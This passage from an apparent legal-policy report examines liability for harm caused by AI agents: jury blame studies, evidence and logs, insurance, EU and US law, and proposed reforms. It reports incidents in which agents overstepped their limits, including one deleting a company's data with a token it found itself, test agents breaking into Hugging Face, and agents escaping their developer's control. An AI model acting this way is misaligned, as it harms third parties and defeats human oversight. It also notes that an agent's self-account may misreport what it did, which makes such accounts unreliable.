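Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of that blame to the victim, the user or both. That figure overstates the problem because it includes people who only scaled up everyone's share, as in the second row. Courts commonly do the same with an insolvent party's share. Relative to that method, 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) shifted blame to the victim or user. That is still a substantial share, and the shift costs the victim money either directly or, in a state with several liability, because the user cannot pay.

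Warning participants that a legal threshold affected the award had little effect on their answers. After learning of the rule, they moved 10 of 258 answers across a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Some who crossed it gave a new reason unrelated to money. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the award, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

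Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. They concede that joint liability would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim alone. Unlike real jurors, participants in the experiment worked alone from short descriptions, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company. It is reasonable evidence that people do not automatically blame the company behind an AI system, but weaker evidence of how often real juries would shift blame away from that company. A victim's lawyer could respond by explaining early in the trial which human decisions lay behind each of the agent's actions.

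### Who holds the logs

Logs are the best evidence for that argument, but the victim rarely has them. The developer of a hosted model can keep the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning and the commands it issued. The deployer knows which passwords it gave the agent and whether anyone approved its actions. The victim can usually see only what happened on its own machines.

American courts can force other parties to share evidence. Once a lawsuit reaches the discovery stage, each side can demand relevant documents, question the other's employees under oath and subpoena companies outside the lawsuit. A victim that does not know who ran the agent can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the company whose servers it used. A judge can protect trade secrets and private data by restricting who sees the records. The main weakness is that discovery usually starts only after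 the victim has filed a complaint, and often only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 also allow courts to order disclosure, and to presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

Companies also delete logs on a schedule. In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them out of court, a judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable to the company. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face incident. A private victim can send a similar request.

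*Acting with AI* relies on logs to divide fault, and would also make keeping usable logs part of a developer's duty of care. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane published the agent's written account of what it had done and called it "the agent on the record". Such an account is much weaker evidence than the log of the agent's commands, because a model can write a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its behaviour.

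Lior argues that courts can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light. By the same reasoning, a jury could infer that someone was careless when a payroll agent wiped a stranger's records, even if the victim has no logs. But the inference would not show whether the developer, the payroll company or the client was at fault. Without logs, jurors would be guessing at the percentages of fault that determine who pays.

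### Insurance

General liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. The standard American policy has long excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property. Technology companies also buy errors-and-omissions insurance for financial losses that their software causes, but these policies often exclude bodily injury and property damage (Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*). A victim who persuades a court that deleted data is property may therefore have trouble collecting the money. The general liability insurer could argue that data is not property under its policy, and the errors-and-omissions insurer could argue that the loss is property damage. The result would depend on how each policy defines its terms.

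Victims' own insurance policies raise the same question. After a cyberattack, one business lost its art files and was left with a slower computer system. Its insurer refused to pay, arguing that data was an "intangible asset", but a federal court sided with the business (ProgramBusiness, *US District Court Upholds Insurance Claim Following Cyber Attack*). When a packing plant lost data, a court rejected its claim because the plant had slowed down without stopping completely, and avoided deciding whether data can suffer physical loss (IRMI, *Is Computer Data Tangible Property or Subject to Physical Loss or Damage*). An insurer that pays can take over its customer's claim, as Travelers did after the CDK attack, but the economic loss rule then applies to the insurer too.

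Some insurers are now excluding AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for management and professional liability policies. A small deployer could renew its usual policy and learn only after an accident that the policy does not cover its agent.

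Other companies sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began insuring businesses against losses from AI systems that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard. An audit gives deployers a reason to restrict agents' access to passwords and require approvals before anything goes wrong. But insurers set prices from past losses, and agents have a short record, so cover may be expensive or limited.

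If the insolvent payroll company had held a $1 million insurance policy that covered its agent, the contractor would have recovered its full $2 million under any of the four rules, as long as the client could pay its share. Some reformers would make such insurance compulsory.

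## What have legislatures already changed?

No legislature has yet required insurance for agents, but several have changed other rules that affect whether a victim gets paid. The European Union has made the largest change by replacing its product liability law. California has abolished one defence. Three American states have also passed safety laws for the biggest AI developers, though these do little for people harmed by agents.

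### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their own laws meeting its requirements. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim must prove a defect, a loss and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

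The directive's definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the directive, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, reached through the cloud or supplied as a service. European legislators have therefore settled whether software is a product, which American judges are still deciding case by case.

Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective even though one of its columns wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. A developer could use that ruling to defend a chatbot's bad advice, but it would be of little use if an agent had deleted files. The recitals describe software as capable of "causing damage through its execution", and deleting files fits that description.

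A software developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's software, such as a payroll firm selling a rebranded agent. If a defect in the underlying model caused the harm, the model's developer is liable too, as the maker of a component. The victim can collect the full amount from either company, and neither a contract nor a national cap can reduce it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

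A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Ordinary retraining by a customer would often not count as substantial, because developers expect it.

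The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an agent program online is therefore exempt, and a non-profit organization usually is too. A company that builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. The exemption ends if the supplier charges a price, or collects personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

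Large companies that give models away will find the exemption harder to use, because supplying a model for free can still be a commercial activity. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can freely use, change and pass on. A developer that publishes only a model's parameters, under a licence that restricts their use, may not meet that description.

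### Updates, learning and unforeseeable behaviour

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, by updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Being able to send updates counts as control. The supplier of a hosted agent can nearly always do this, so it is liable for a bad update and for failing to fix a known danger. A manufacturer is not responsible if the owner refuses to install an update.

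Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. If learning substantially changes an AI system, the law treats it as a newly supplied product from that moment.

Another provision, the development risk defence, could undo part of this. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer could argue that nobody had the means to discover that its model, while filing invoices, would break into a server.

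The defence is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the developer knew. This test applies for as long as the developer controls the product, so the supplier of a hosted agent cannot rely on what experts knew at launch once other companies have reported similar accidents. A victim can also argue that the defect was a missing approval step before deletions, which any engineer could have discovered. The defence could still defeat a claim by the victim of a new kind of failure in an otherwise well-designed agent.

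Member states may remove the defence, so the outcome can depend on where the victim lives. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. This matters because an agent's raw log may run to thousands of commands. The court can order disclosure only of evidence the defendant has, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, such as a cloud company that hosted the agent.

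Courts must presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

According to the recitals, a product breaks such a rule if it lacks legally required logging. If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation.

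A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complex technology, and do not require the claimant to explain how an AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed lower thresholds for this presumption, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows them.

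The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, the rule on obvious malfunctions is more generous to claimants than the American malfunction doctrine, since they do not have to rule out other causes first. A developer cannot defend itself by listing everything that might go wrong, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page and a defective agent follows it, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the victim's own carelessness can.

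### The losses that count

Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. Compensation for data includes the cost of restoring it, but if a free backup exists, the person may have no loss to claim.

The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The rule for data is stricter, because the recitals exclude data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. If an agent ruins a laptop that a self-employed photographer uses for both work and leisure, she can claim for the laptop and her family photographs, but not for her clients' wedding pictures.

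The directive does not allow claims for pure financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination on their own. A person whose agent signs an expensive contract therefore cannot recover that loss under the directive. Someone whose personal data an agent copies may have a claim under the EU's data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

The table applies these rules to a private user and to the two main incidents of 2026, as if those incidents had happened in Europe under the new law.

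| Question | PocketOS | Hugging Face | Private user whose family photographs an agent deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a product? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was it on the market or in service in the EU? | Yes, if the tool was sold there | Only if OpenAI first used it there commercially | Yes |
| Could the victim show a defect? | Probably | Probably, with the help of the presumptions | Probably |
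| Is the victim a natural person? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the loss covered? | No, it is business data | No, it is business data and clean-up costs | Yes, unless a free backup exists |

PocketOS would overcome the obstacles that make an American product claim difficult, but it would still lose because it is a company. Its customers' claims would fail too. Someone who runs a car rental business alone is a natural person, but the lost bookings are professional data. A traveller who found no car waiting would also have no claim, because the loss would be only financial.

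The result for Hugging Face is more surprising, because the directive partly closes the gap for agents that nobody sold. A company that develops a product "for their own use" is a manufacturer. The directive covers a product even if it was never on the market, once its maker puts it into service, which means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If a developer in Dublin used an unreleased agent to run its customer service and the agent wiped a stranger's home computer, the stranger would have a claim. In the same case, an American court would probably find no sale or distribution.

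OpenAI could still argue that it ran the tests outside the EU, or that a safety test is not the kind of use the rule is meant to cover. Hugging Face would lose before a court reached either argument, because it is a company claiming for business losses.

### Which countries have acted

The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but a correction changed the date. The old law still applies to earlier products, although a substantial update to an existing agent probably brings it under the directive.

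In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, with those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven more had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of these countries may have acted since.

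A delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for failing to act. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so victims there will have rights that victims in the rest of the United Kingdom lack.

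### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Companies and people with purely financial losses must use national contract law or fault-based tort law, which vary widely. French law allows compensation for almost any loss caused by fault, while German tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims. It would have covered any victim, including companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault and showed both that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output and that the output caused the damage. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied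 only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators. Industry groups had argued that the proposal would duplicate the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The duplication argument is weak for companies, which have no claim under the product rules. But the proposal would have left each country's definitions of fault and compensable loss unchanged, so a German company with a purely financial loss would usually still have had no claim. The presumption would also have done little for Hugging Face, which knows how the agents got in and would mainly need to prove that OpenAI was careless.

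### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI is broad enough to include chatbots, agents and self-driving cars. Because the law covers anyone who "used" the system, ordinary users cannot make this argument either.

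*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with the banned argument. Its main example of the argument was Air Canada's failed attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the ban would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

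The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The final text lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

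That exception leaves developers their most important argument. A developer cannot say "the agent did it, not us", but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes a navigation system that accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins if the company's design or testing was flawed, whatever the system "decided", but the statute does not help the pedestrian if neither was flawed.

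No court appears to have applied the law in a published ruling. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". It may matter most in jury trials, where a defendant can no longer invite jurors to blame the machine. As Alston & Bird notes, it does not affect federal criminal law, so it does not supply the missing intent under the hacking statute.

### State safety laws and the injured person

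California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has also been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but the law gives no such right to people harmed by a model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers traded away liability provisions in the final version after lobbying by the technology industry.

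The thresholds are also far above the losses seen so far. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so a victim could not get a copy that way.

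New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks from large developers and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 expressly created no private right to sue. The Illinois law, which takes effect the same day, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

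These laws can still help a victim indirectly. Jurors can use the published frameworks as a benchmark, and an Illinois audit could show that the developer knew about a weakness before it caused harm. The victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and obtain any unpublished audit findings through the court.

California relied on much older laws when it sued OpenAI over its agents on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation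 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Hugging Face would receive nothing directly if the state won, because civil penalties go to the government. Under the unfair competition law, a court can order a company to return money it obtained unfairly but cannot award damages, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. The case could still produce evidence for later suits, especially about the 80 incidents.

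In November, four advocacy groups brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking an injunction rather than compensation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several victims, including a police department in Philadelphia that received a false report from an AI agent.

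### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than any of these laws in deciding in advance who is responsible, but it covers only vehicles. The government authorizes a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. The safety principles must be designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

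While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle is driven. That person must still take over when the vehicle issues a proper request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Regulators can fine the company, suspend its authorization or order it to put right the harm it caused. Hiding safety information from regulators is a crime. The government has said it aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

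The 2024 Act mainly moves criminal and regulatory responsibility. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to find out whether the sensor, the model or a missed update caused the crash.

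That order of events would help an agent's victim, who is usually the person least able to investigate. But the scheme depends on features that agents lack. Every car has a registration number, compulsory insurance and a single job that people already know how to do well. An agent may have no visible owner, and there is no general standard of competent human conduct for a system that both writes code and negotiates contracts. A similar scheme would be easiest to apply to narrow, identifiable uses, such as agents that make payments.

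For AI in general, England has so far explained its existing law rather than changed it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI harms. According to the Solicitors Journal, the taskforce concluded that contract and negligence may cover many cases but need adapting. It also found that vicarious liability is difficult to apply directly to an AI system, although an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one carelessly.

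### Singapore's discussion paper

Singapore has looked specifically at AI agents but has not legislated. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). A working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry prepared it between March and May, as PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* (2026) reports. The paper deals only with private law and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026).

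The paper applies two possible regimes, negligence and strict liability, to the same hypothetical accident. Like the British taskforce, it finds that existing law may handle many cases but needs adaptation. Strict liability would make compensation more certain, though the Solicitors Journal notes the objection that it would treat careful and careless companies alike.

An earlier Singapore case shows why the country's judges may need new rules. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, because the programmer chose the rule that produced the price. When an AI agent agrees to a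 sponsorship in Davos, no programmer has written a rule about sponsorships, so there may be no relevant state of mind.

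## Which proposed reforms would close which gaps?

Members of Congress have proposed several new liability rules for AI, but neither chamber appears to have passed any of them. Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Some proposals would make it easier for victims to sue, others would protect developers, and one would mainly regulate which agents may use online services.

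### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 30 September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from his office, Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker.

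The bill would let victims sue in federal court, so a state law that limits products to tangible objects would no longer stop them. Developers would be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The bill also replaces the usual term "manufacturing" with the "development or process used to produce" the system, which could help a victim argue that bad training is a defect in itself.

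The bill also appears to cover agents that nobody sold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system for their own or someone else's use. OpenAI would meet that definition for its unreleased research model. Hugging Face would still have to show that the model was defective, although its best complaint is about how OpenAI ran the test.

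Hugging Face might not be able to sue, because the summary lists the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs, but not companies. However, the title of the section on developers refers to harm to a "Business or Consumer". If courts took the list literally, a company would have to rely on an attorney general to sue over its loss.

The bill would reduce the protection that contracts give developers. It would make unenforceable any clause that waives a right to sue or unreasonably limits liability, including one between a developer and a deployer. A payroll company whose contract capped the developer's liability at $30,000 could ask a court to disregard the cap.

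Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that any other deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. If not, the deployer would be liable in the developer's place and could try to recover the money later. That would help victims but be hard on a small firm that runs a free model from an unreachable foreign developer. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, which is meant to reduce this problem.

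The Act would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. People who lost data in 2026 could therefore use the Act, though defendants would surely challenge its retroactive application. States could keep stronger protections, so developers who want a single national rule would not get one.

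### Liability for hacking by agents

The federal hacking statute has little force when an agent breaks into a computer and no person intended it to. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

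The news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill with separate liability tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

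OpenAI would easily meet the knowledge part of the developer test, because it was measuring its models' ability to hack. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence claim. But Hugging Face could recover its clean-up costs, which the hacking statute covers and negligence law may not. Congress would also have to override the current statute's ban on civil claims for negligent software design.

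The criminal part is harder to defend. A developer that "should have known" about a danger may only have been careless, and serious crimes usually require more than carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Even if prosecutors used that power sparingly, engineers who discovered a dangerous ability would have a new reason not to write it down. The civil part would compensate victims without that risk.

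The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose agent signed an expensive contract, or a builder whom an agent defamed. PocketOS is a borderline case, because its coding tool used an access token it had found on its own. If an American's agent took another customer's place in a fitness class, the loss would probably fall below the $5,000 minimum for many civil claims under the current statute.

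Hawley's priorities differ from those of much of his party. At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September 2026, most other Republicans stressed competition with China, Roll Call reported. The day before, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding". A victim could not sue for a breach of that commitment. But it describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt, so a victim's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what careful companies do.

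A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would set security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Those standards could serve the same purpose in court, with more authority.

### Trahan's draft for outside victims

On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

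Trahan's draft addresses the right people, since strangers have no contract to sue under and may have no product claim. But strangers can already sue for negligence, so the draft's value depends on which obstacles it removes. The most important are the need to prove carelessness and the economic loss rule. A federal statute could address both by adopting Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and his wider duty of care. The draft's terms may change before Trahan introduces it.

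Trahan also worked on a bipartisan discussion draft, released in June, that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could stop states from passing their own liability laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state rules but let states provide greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

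### A model bill for the states

The model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, is stricter than the AI LEAD Act on several points. No state appears to have enacted the model bill.

The proposal would treat a frontier model as a product even if the model is intangible, keeps learning or reaches customers as a service. To count as a frontier model, a model must handle at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. The models behind today's leading agents would probably qualify, but a weak model behind a payroll agent might not, even if that agent erased just as many records.

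Like California's law, the model bill would stop defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It would also bar the argument that the model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design", which would weaken the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A developer could still argue that the model was not defective, but complying with regulations or industry practice would not be enough to prove it.

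A court deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether people could really have stopped it. An agent working closely with a person might need approval for each action, while one working alone might need fixed limits, monitoring and a way to halt it. A control that nobody could use in practice would not protect the developer. Courts already consider safer designs, but this list would give a victim like PocketOS a statutory basis for complaining about a missing approval step.

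Developers would have to keep records of testing, incidents and model behaviour for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable to it. This would address the victim's lack of logs well, because the developer controls the evidence and would be worse off if it failed to keep it.

Developers, distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and a contract could not make a deployer reimburse the developer. But the definition of a deployer is too broad, because it includes anyone who "uses" a frontier model for their own purposes. A person who asked an agent to recover an overpayment could be liable for the full loss if the developer could not pay. Legislators could exclude ordinary consumers from the definition without weakening the rest of the proposal.

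The bill may not fully close the gap for agents that nobody sold. It classifies developers as manufacturers and covers models used internally, but it relies on each state's existing product law, which usually requires a sale or distribution. It also does not define harm, so a court could still apply the economic loss rule.

### Authorization and records

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill concerns consumer agents that shop, manage accounts or post online for their users. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a "right of delegation", which would let people appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms. The platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms.

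FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists three grounds on which a platform could refuse an agent under the draft: the agent is unregistered, it has repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or its user has withdrawn consent. Amazon therefore could not exclude a registered shopping agent just because it competed with Amazon's own. But the bill is written for agents that connect through a separate interface, and does not cover those that control the customer's browser, as Perplexity's does.

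The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and accept duties that no contract could waive. They would have to follow the user's instructions, act with ordinary prudence, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records that the user could check in real time. An agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. The bill would also benefit third parties, since it is meant to let websites see that an agent has valid authorization.

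These records would help show what a user had authorized, but the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who pays when the agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not divide that loss among the user, hotel, platform and provider. The FTC could penalize the provider, but individuals generally cannot sue under FTC rules.

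The law firm also warns that compulsory access could give attackers more ways into a platform. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before release, which more closely addresses what went wrong at OpenAI.

### Protection for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield AI developers from many civil suits if they published certain information about their systems, NBC News reported. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain responsible for how they used the systems. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill excludes self-driving vehicles. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

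The reasoning behind the RISE Act works for a tool that gives advice. A doctor who knows a system's limits and can reject its suggestion is well placed to prevent a mistake. But an agent that sends a file or deletes a record may act before the professional sees anything. A published description of the model would not help the professional stop the action, and the developer could have built in an approval step.

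In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress stop states from punishing developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. By the autumn, officials were presenting lawsuits as the alternative to new rules. The two positions are compatible if the limit covers only misuse, since nobody is misusing an agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative. But if Congress extended the protection to private claims, victims of scams and cyberattacks would lose a defendant who can pay.

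Dean Ball's case against expansive tort liability begins with his objection to having many authorities set rules for AI developers. In the findings of his draft federal statute, he warns that differing state rules on the design, training, testing and release of models burden commerce, fragment safety practices and hurt start-ups and open-source projects. The same worry applies to tort law, because judges and juries in each state decide after the event what a developer should have done. But Ball's draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI and would preserve laws of general application, including the common law, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably survive.

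Ball's wider proposal is a safe harbour, which protects developers from some liability if they meet set conditions. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses "carrot" for this kind of bargain, in which developers would accept outside audits and disclose their practices in exchange for facing fewer suits.

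The best argument for a safe harbour is that tort law discourages developers from looking for dangers, because their own findings can become evidence against them. Immunity removes that fear, but it leaves the loss with third parties who never agreed to bear it, and a developer that has passed its audit has less reason to take precautions the auditor never considered. Warner's bill takes a milder approach. A provider certified by a recognized body would be presumed to have complied with the law unless someone proved otherwise. A similar presumption of reasonable care in negligence cases would reward testing and still let a victim prove that a company had ignored a warning.

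### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Other reformers would make developers pay even if they had been careful. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1977 guide for judges on this point, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- whether it creates a high risk of harm to people, land or movable property
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
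- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement's shorter test requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use.

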